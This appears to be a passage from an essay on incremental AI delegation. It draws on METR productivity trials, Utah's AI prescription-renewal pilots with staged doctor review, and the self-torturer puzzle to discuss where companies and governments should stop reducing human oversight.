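In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet the developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. This was an ordinary mistake about a single comparison, and METR could detect it because it recorded the time instead of relying on the developers' impressions.

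METR thinks that slowdown has since become a speedup. In August 2025, it began a second trial with newer tools, involving ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the speedup.

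The trial's results understate the speedup because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, since they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which kept more people and tasks out of the trial. It believes that developers' growing expectations of AI mattered more than the pay, but it cannot separate the two effects exactly.

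The refusals also make it harder to compare later positions with position 0, because that comparison needs people who are willing to work there. One developer likened working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This reluctance may mean only that the tools are good, or it may mean that going back has become difficult, and we can't tell from the trial which is true.

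METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. METR had expected this gap because people use AI for jobs it does quickly but that matter less, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't really need. A manager who judged AI by speed alone would be using an efficiency proxy.

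Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's staff, who know how far developers misjudged themselves in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also recalled a 30 per cent gain for March 2025, when the first trial was recording a slowdown. But the survey covered different people from the trial, and a slower developer can still produce more valuable work.

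On this evidence, the sequence doesn't get past the first question, because few of the people in it seem to think the end is worse. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR treats that figure as weak evidence. A software company might still regret the change if its staff no longer understood their own code. METR's trials measured time, so they can't show whether that will happen.

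### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah waives some of its laws so that companies can test AI that prescribes medicine, and the plans for these pilots set out the delegation steps in advance. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that they choose from about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4. A second company, Legion, may renew some psychiatric prescriptions, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A third, Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

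In all three pilots, doctors review less as the AI handles more cases:

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | A stage of 500 patients |
| Doctors review only a sample | 5 to 10 per cent each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

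The figures for Doctronic come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Nonalgorithmic describes a stricter version, in which doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. That would be safer, because good results with blood pressure pills are weak evidence of good results with antidepressants.

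The rules for moving from one stage to the next vary in precision. Doctronic's draft agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds only that the company must show consistent safety at each stage before the next can begin. For Legion, the department requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

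These stages detect common mistakes well but not rare ones. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals. It has a 29 per cent chance of getting through all 1,250 fully reviewed cases without making one. If it then renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 5 to 10 per cent of them, they will find a dangerous mistake about once every 10 to 20 months.

The two sides in Utah disagree about whether the end result would be worse. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment, and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that doctors were still approving every renewal and that it could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The board had learned of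 the pilot only after it began, so it had never approved the steps that led to it. The two groups can disagree in this way without either having to hold a cycle of judgments.

They disagree partly about what position 0 was like. The medical board describes renewal as a clinical decision, whereas the Utah Department of Commerce's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, calls it administrative work. Doctronic's proposal adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is true, an AI that runs through eight checks, including side effects, allergies and interactions with other drugs, might be more careful than the system it replaces. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should have access to patients' health records, it sensibly looks at how much information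 clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription.

The question about a single owner also matters, because the company saves doctors' time at each stage while patients bear most of the harm from a missed side effect. The law brings these interests closer together, since patients can still sue Doctronic, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to limit its liability for harm in its terms of service. But patients can sue only over harm they know about, and someone who spends a year on the second-best drug may never find out that a better one was available.

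Efficiency proxies could become a problem at the last stage, when Doctronic's doctors review only a sample. The draft agreement then adds two measures, patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy, and both could improve while the quality of prescribing falls. But the earlier measures stay in place, and TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the pilot will also track safety, cost and whether patients keep taking their medicine.

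The results so far do not settle the question. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic says its AI agreed with doctors in 97 per cent of cases and that it knows of no patient who was harmed. But a reviewing doctor who sees only the patient's answers to the AI could miss the same problem as the AI. TechRepublic cites an analysis in JAMA Health Forum that credited the state with meaningful safeguards but found limited evidence from before the launch and a need for independent evaluation.

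The handover is easy to reverse for now. Doctronic's draft agreement runs for twelve months, and either side may end it at any time. With so few requests, clinics have had no reason to dismiss the staff who handle renewals. But the next steps may come quickly. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The state responds that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch.

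Utah could put the last question to the people involved. There are four arrangements, which make six pairs to compare: a doctor renews the prescription, or an AI renews it and a doctor checks every case beforehand, every case afterwards, or only a sample. State officials, members of the medical board and patients who live far from a doctor could each judge all six pairs, with full descriptions of what each arrangement costs and what it misses. We expect that the groups would disagree with one another and that most people would be consistent. If some people approved every reduction in review, ranked checking only a sample below renewal by a doctor, and stood by all of those judgments after seeing the conflict, their answers would merit philosophers' attention.

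## What to do about a true cycle, and what the wrong remedy does

A director may work through all five questions and still find each position worse than some other, but has to choose one anyway. Suppose the director follows a rule like the 50-point one above, so that the later of two positions is better if they are fewer than five steps apart, and the earlier is better otherwise. Position 4 then beats position 0, position 5 beats position 4, and position 0 beats position 5.

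Under this rule, the next step always looks better than staying put, so a director who compares only neighbouring positions will go all the way to position 10. To stop earlier, the director has to compare whole paths, such as "go to position 4 and stay there" with "go to position 10".

### Fixing a stopping point in advance

Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2015) explains in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that, for Quinn, a reasonable plan stays binding as long as the planner correctly anticipated what would happen. Someone who planned to stop at setting 300 should refuse setting 301, even though it looks better, because they knew from the start that it would.

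White borrows Carlson's rule for choosing where to stop, which is to go to the highest setting that you prefer to every lower one. For our director this is position 4, which beats positions 0 to 3. Position 5 and all later positions lose to position 0. If some pairs are too hard to compare, Carlson suggests using a coarser series, so the self-torturer might consider only settings 0, 50, 100 and so on. If 300 beats every earlier setting on that list and 350 loses to one of them, the self-torturer should stop at 300.

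Keeping to the plan is harder than making it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two common aids. People can make breaking the plan expensive, as a pension scheme does by charging for early withdrawals, or they can remove their own power to break it, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. The insurer could write its limit into its articles of association, so that only a vote of the policyholders could change it. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks a rational planner can often manage without such aids by considering future regret. Directors who move the limit once because the next step looks good can expect to do so again and to regret the result.

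Some defenders of resoluteness take it much further. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you already have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen conclude that if you did well to form the plan, you should drink. Many people find this absurd, but they can still approve of the insurer's limit, because directors who keep abandoning their limit end up at position 10, whereas refusing the toxin spares you a day's illness and loses you nothing.

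White's own objection is that a plan binds only people who made one. The insurer's directors approved ten steps without planning where to stop, so their mistake cannot be that they broke a plan. White proposes that people should take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start. The step from position 4 to position 5 fails this test whether or not anyone made a plan. But if positions 4 and 5 had been the only ones available, a director could reasonably have chosen position 5.

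This rule applies only when people knew enough at the start to plan, and nothing relevant has since changed in a way they could not have foreseen. Progress in AI will often violate the second condition. A limit set when the AI misjudged one complex claim in five need not bind a board whose AI misjudges one in five hundred. But the directors should not move the limit just because the next step looks like an improvement, since they could have predicted at the start that it would.

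The director also has to choose early. If the company has reached position 7 and cannot go back, only positions 7 to 10 remain, and the director judges position 10 better than the other three. Someone who believes in a true cycle should therefore continue to the end once the early positions are no longer available. People who find this hard to accept have another reason to doubt that the cycle was real.

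Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman do not rely on a fixed stopping point. They think the self-torturer has a vague aim, to live without much pain, which no single advance defeats. Writing a good book is similar, since no particular hour at the desk is essential but the author must work for enough of them. On this view, the self-torturer's mistake lies in the whole pattern of choices. White agrees that the pattern matters but objects that people still would not know when to refuse a step. A board that aimed to "keep the company under human control" could honestly say at each of ten meetings that this was not the time to refuse.

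### Judging positions by category

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, considers it very misleading to describe the puzzle as one about ending up with something worse than you started with. In a cycle, even a sensible stopping point is worse than some other option, as position 4 is worse than position 5. So being worse than position 0 is not enough to make position 10 the wrong place to stop.

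Andreou proposes judging options by category as well as in pairs. The director might call positions 0 to 5 acceptable, 6 to 8 poor, and 9 and 10 terrible. A rational person may choose an option that loses to another in a direct comparison, but should not end up in a lower category than necessary. As Thoma explains, the boundaries between categories are vague, so no single step clearly leads from an acceptable position to a poor one. Andreou therefore applies the requirement to the whole series of choices.

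Thoma doubts that the categories are needed, because a rule based on pairwise comparisons can exclude the worst outcomes. An option is *covered* if another option beats both it and everything it beats. Position 10 beats positions 6 to 9, but position 0 beats all of those and position 10 as well, so the director has no reason to choose position 10. The same argument excludes position 9 but not position 8, because position 8 beats position 4 and position 0 does not. Thoma expects the uncovered options to be in the top category if a person's judgments are coherent. A director who calls position 8 poor would have to reconsider either the category or some of the comparisons.

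The categories are also hard to combine with a true cycle of betterness, because under Nebel's principle ten improvements cannot lead from a good position to a terrible one. Andreou's proposal avoids this difficulty when only preferences are cyclic. A director who thinks betterness itself is cyclic could define the categories by something narrower than overall value, such as whether a wronged claimant can reach someone with the power to help.

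### How to recognise the right place

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, asks Andreou several questions on behalf of people who think rational preferences never form cycles. On their simple account of the self-torturer, the first $10,000 is worth more than the first small increase in pain, but each further payment matters less as the self-torturer gets richer. At some setting the next payment is no longer worth the extra pain, and the self-torturer should stop there. Economists work out the best level of pollution in the same way. The account also explains Andreou's categories, since the good settings are the ones near the best one. Budolfson asks what Andreou would say to someone who finds this account convincing.

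Budolfson then describes a case that supports Andreou's view. Suppose you know you are at the best setting and have one chance to advance one setting for another $10,000. Advancing would make you slightly worse off overall, yet it seems reasonable because you would notice the extra money but not the extra pain. One principle that would support this judgment permits you to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. But a person who applied that principle a thousand times would end up in agony, so Budolfson asks whether Andreou accepts it or has a different explanation.

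Neither theory is much help to someone who has to decide. At setting 0, nobody knows what it is like to live with great wealth and constant pain, so nobody can say whether the best setting is 15 or 400. Budolfson advises advancing until you can tell you have passed the best setting, and then stopping.

This is good advice if going slightly too far does little harm. Budolfson compares the self-torturer's position to a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. On day *n* you may stop or stay in. Staying in wins you $10,000 if the number is greater than *n* and loses you $100 otherwise. You should stay in until you first lose, because finding the number costs only $100.

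Suppose the first loss is $5 million. On day 500, if you have won every day, 501 numbers remain possible and one of them would make you lose. The expected gain from staying in is (500 × $10,000 − $5,000,000)/501, which is zero, and on every later day it is negative. You should stop after about 500 days, although nothing has gone wrong and you still have no idea which number would make you lose. The insurer is playing this second game if one of its steps would remove the last people able to undo the other steps. Its directors then need to set a limit before they have any evidence that they have gone too far.

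### Choosing without settling whether betterness is transitive

Giving up transitivity may not make the director's choice easier. Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, argues that it lets people keep their judgments about pairs but does not settle which option they should take when the whole series is available.

Horta goes through several ways to choose from the pain series. We could always pick the shortest pain, always pick the mildest, or add up the total suffering. We could also set a critical level, rule out any pain more intense than that, and stop at some middle option M. People can use any of these methods whether they accept or reject transitivity. Horta draws the same conclusion in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* and thinks it weakens the case against transitivity.

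Horta sees a problem with stopping in the middle. If M is the best option, it must be better than both its neighbours, yet whatever makes M better than one seems to make it worse than the other. People who accept transitivity have to say that the step after M is not an improvement, however much it looks like one. Those who believe in cycles can follow Quinn or Andreou and stop at M while admitting that the next option is better.

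Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, largely agrees that rejecting transitivity does not help anyone decide what to do. But he points out that an unhelpful view may still be true, and that if some questions about the best outcome had no answer, that would be worth knowing. Horta and Temkin can both be right, so the insurer's board can agree on a stopping point even if some directors accept transitivity and others do not.

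### Lines that keep people in control

Governments could set limits for every company at once. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His reason, given in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good while keeping it away from people who would misuse it.

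The first guardrail is a principle and does not set an exact limit. The insurer clearly satisfies it at position 5, where adjusters still check one refusal in twenty and managers hear appeals, and clearly fails it at position 10. Position 7 is less clear, because a second AI system does the checking but managers can still overturn a refusal if the claimant appeals. To decide whether position 7 is allowed, a government would have to specify how often people must review the AI's decisions and how many of its errors they should catch.

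The line also has to cover control that people have but neglect to use. A House of Lords Library briefing describes a "passive" loss of control, which could occur if people stopped appropriately overseeing AI systems. The line should therefore depend on what people actually do, measured by indicators like those for human influence, as well as on their formal powers.

Any exact line can be called arbitrary. If a law requires people to review 20 per cent of refusals, a company can ask what is wrong with 19. Budolfson notes that his single-choice case can be used against any exact stopping point, including one chosen by a plan. If a company is exactly at the line and is offered one more step and no others, the step may well look reasonable. White can reply that companies rarely get only one such offer. If the argument justifies going from 20 to 19, it also justifies going from 19 to 18.

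The objection shows that the exact number is often arbitrary, but that may not matter much. In the example where the insurer's monthly reports left out part of the value, positions 2 to 5 were worth 5, 6, 6 and 5. Directors who picked one of these four at random would end at most 1 point below the best, while directors with no limit would end at −15, which is 21 points below it. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same harmless way. A precise limit also makes it obvious when someone has crossed it, whereas companies could interpret a duty to review "a reasonable share" a little more loosely every year.

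Step 7 takes away the adjusters' remaining work, and step 9 removes the last human appeal. Both steps change what the company can correct later, so a limit just before either one would not be arbitrary, provided the company's position at that point is acceptable.

### When the remedy does not fit the cause

Directors who wrongly believe they are in a true cycle may settle for a stopping point when they should be looking for a mistake. Suppose again that the company is worth 100 at position 0, that nine of the steps each add 2, and that one takes away 25. If the bad step was step 2 and the directors stop at position 4, the company is worth 100 + 2 − 25 + 2 + 2 = 81, which is less than the 93 it would be worth at position 10. If they found and reversed the bad step without affecting the others, the company would keep all nine improvements and be worth 118.

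Better information does not help the 100 competing insurers. Even if all of them know that they will end at −2, each still gains 2.95 by delegating.

Resolve does not help the insurers either if only one has it, because a company that keeps to its limit while the other 99 delegate ends at −4.95. Being able to reverse cheaply does not help on its own, because the first company to bring back its human staff would also fall to −4.95. The insurers need a rule that makes them all reverse together, and cheap reversal is useful only once they have one.

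An agreement can make things worse if the parties share a faulty measure. Suppose 100 insurers, each with its own separate market, can each take up to ten steps that look good in the monthly reports. Without an agreement, half stop at position 3, worth 6 each, because their directors are cautious, and half go to position 10, worth −15 each. Their total is 50 × 6 − 50 × 15 = −450. If they instead adopt a common standard that requires every step that cuts cost and delay, all of them end at −15, for a total of −1,500. They also lose the 50 cautious companies whose results could have exposed the mistake. A law on pacing AI development could fail in the same way if it relied on tests that missed what mattered.

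A ban on delegation can forfeit a lot of value. In the example of deciding now or later, delegating at once was worth 3.6 to the company when it could reverse the decision at a cost of 1. A permanent ban would leave it with 0. A temporary ban that ended once the results were in would leave it with 3.0, but only if someone was still allowed to try the AI during the ban to produce those results.

Finally, better measurement does not break a true cycle. The director described at the start of this section has left nothing out, yet Voorhoeve and Binmore's baseline method gives contradictory answers depending on the baseline. Position 4 is better than position 0 and position 6 is worse, so the director should choose position 4 if the baseline is position 0. But position 6 is better than position 5 and position 4 is worse, so the director should choose position 6 if the baseline is position 5. More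 precise figures would not change either result.

The table sets the main remedies against the explanations.

| Why the end looks worse | Fuller measures, with every position compared with the start | A tax or rule for all companies | Spare staff and a tested way back | A fixed limit on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reports leave out part of the value | Corrects the cause | Spreads the error if it uses the same reports | Helps once someone notices the loss | Reduces the loss if set early enough |
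| Directors overlook small losses | Corrects the cause | Does not correct the directors' judgment | Helps once someone notices the loss | Reduces the loss if set early enough |
| Some steps are merely not worse | Shows when the company has fallen below an earlier position | Does not correct the directors' judgment | Allows a return to the better position | Reduces the loss if set early enough |
| Companies gain at one another's expense | Leaves each at −2 | Corrects the cause if it covers enough of them | Leaves the first to go back at −4.95 | Works only if it binds the others too |
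| The company gives up its way back | Helps if it counts the value of waiting | Stops rivals from undercutting a company that keeps spare staff | Corrects the cause | Protects the way back but may give up 3.6 |
| Betterness forms a true cycle | Leaves the cycle in place | Does not settle where to stop | Allows a return to the start, where the same steps look better again | Provides a place to stop |

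### What to do before the cause is known

The directors will often have to act before they know which row describes their case, so they should first postpone any step that would remove the last people able to do the work. Little is lost if this turns out to be unnecessary. In the example of deciding now or later, waiting is worth 3.0, while delegating at once is worth 3.6 if the company can go back cheaply and 1.6 if it cannot. If *p* is the probability that it can, delegating at once is worth 1.6 + 2*p* on average. This is more than 3.0 only when *p* is above 0.7, so directors who are less than 70 per cent sure that they can go back cheaply should wait.

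While they wait, the directors can give the remaining adjusters a random share of the claims. For the same money, this keeps the adjusters in practice as a fallback and gives the company a better measure of how the AI compares with people. The directors should then add to their reports what they had left out, and compare each position with position 0. These two changes correct most of the mistakes that a single company can make, or reduce the harm from them.

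If the steps still look good for the company but bad for everyone together, the insurer should ask for a common rule early, because legislation takes years. Legislators should still settle what the rule measures before they make it binding. Until the rule takes effect, a company that holds back alone has to decide how much of the 2.95 it can give up.

A permanent limit should come last, because it gives up the most if the directors have misjudged the cause. By then they will also know more about what each position is worth and can place the limit better. If they suspect a true cycle, they can act before proving it. They can choose a stopping point that is better than every earlier position, write down what kind of new evidence would justify moving it, and refuse to move it for any other reason.
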